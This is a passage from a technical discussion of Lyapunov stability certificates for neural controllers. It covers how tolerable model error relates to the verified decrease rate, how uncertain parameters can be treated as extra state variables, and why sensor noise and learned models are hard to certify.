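The real state then stays in the certified sublevel set, where L is below m, as long as Me is at most ηm and the set lies far enough inside B. L eventually settles at or below Me/η. For the halving rule on the interval from −1 to 1, η is 0.75 and M is 2. With an error of 0.01 per step, the state is guaranteed to come within about 0.16 of the target, although it actually comes within 0.02. A slow verified decrease leaves little room for errors in the model. With η = 0.1, as in the sample code of Li and colleagues, m = 1 and M still 2, the guarantee no longer holds once e exceeds 0.05.

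A proof can account for some of these errors. Han and colleagues tested LAC with poles of different lengths, and a proof for one length does not cover the others. A verifier can treat the length as an additional state variable that never changes, and prove the decrease for a whole range of lengths at once. Each uncertain parameter adds a dimension to the box, which increases the computation more than any other addition.

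Other errors are harder to describe in advance. The proofs for controllers with partial measurements in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* allow for uncertainty only in the initial conditions, not for sensor noise during the run. The equations may also omit friction, delays and worn parts. A model learned from data would need a value of e that holds at every state in the region, which a finite set of transitions cannot establish without further assumptions about the system.
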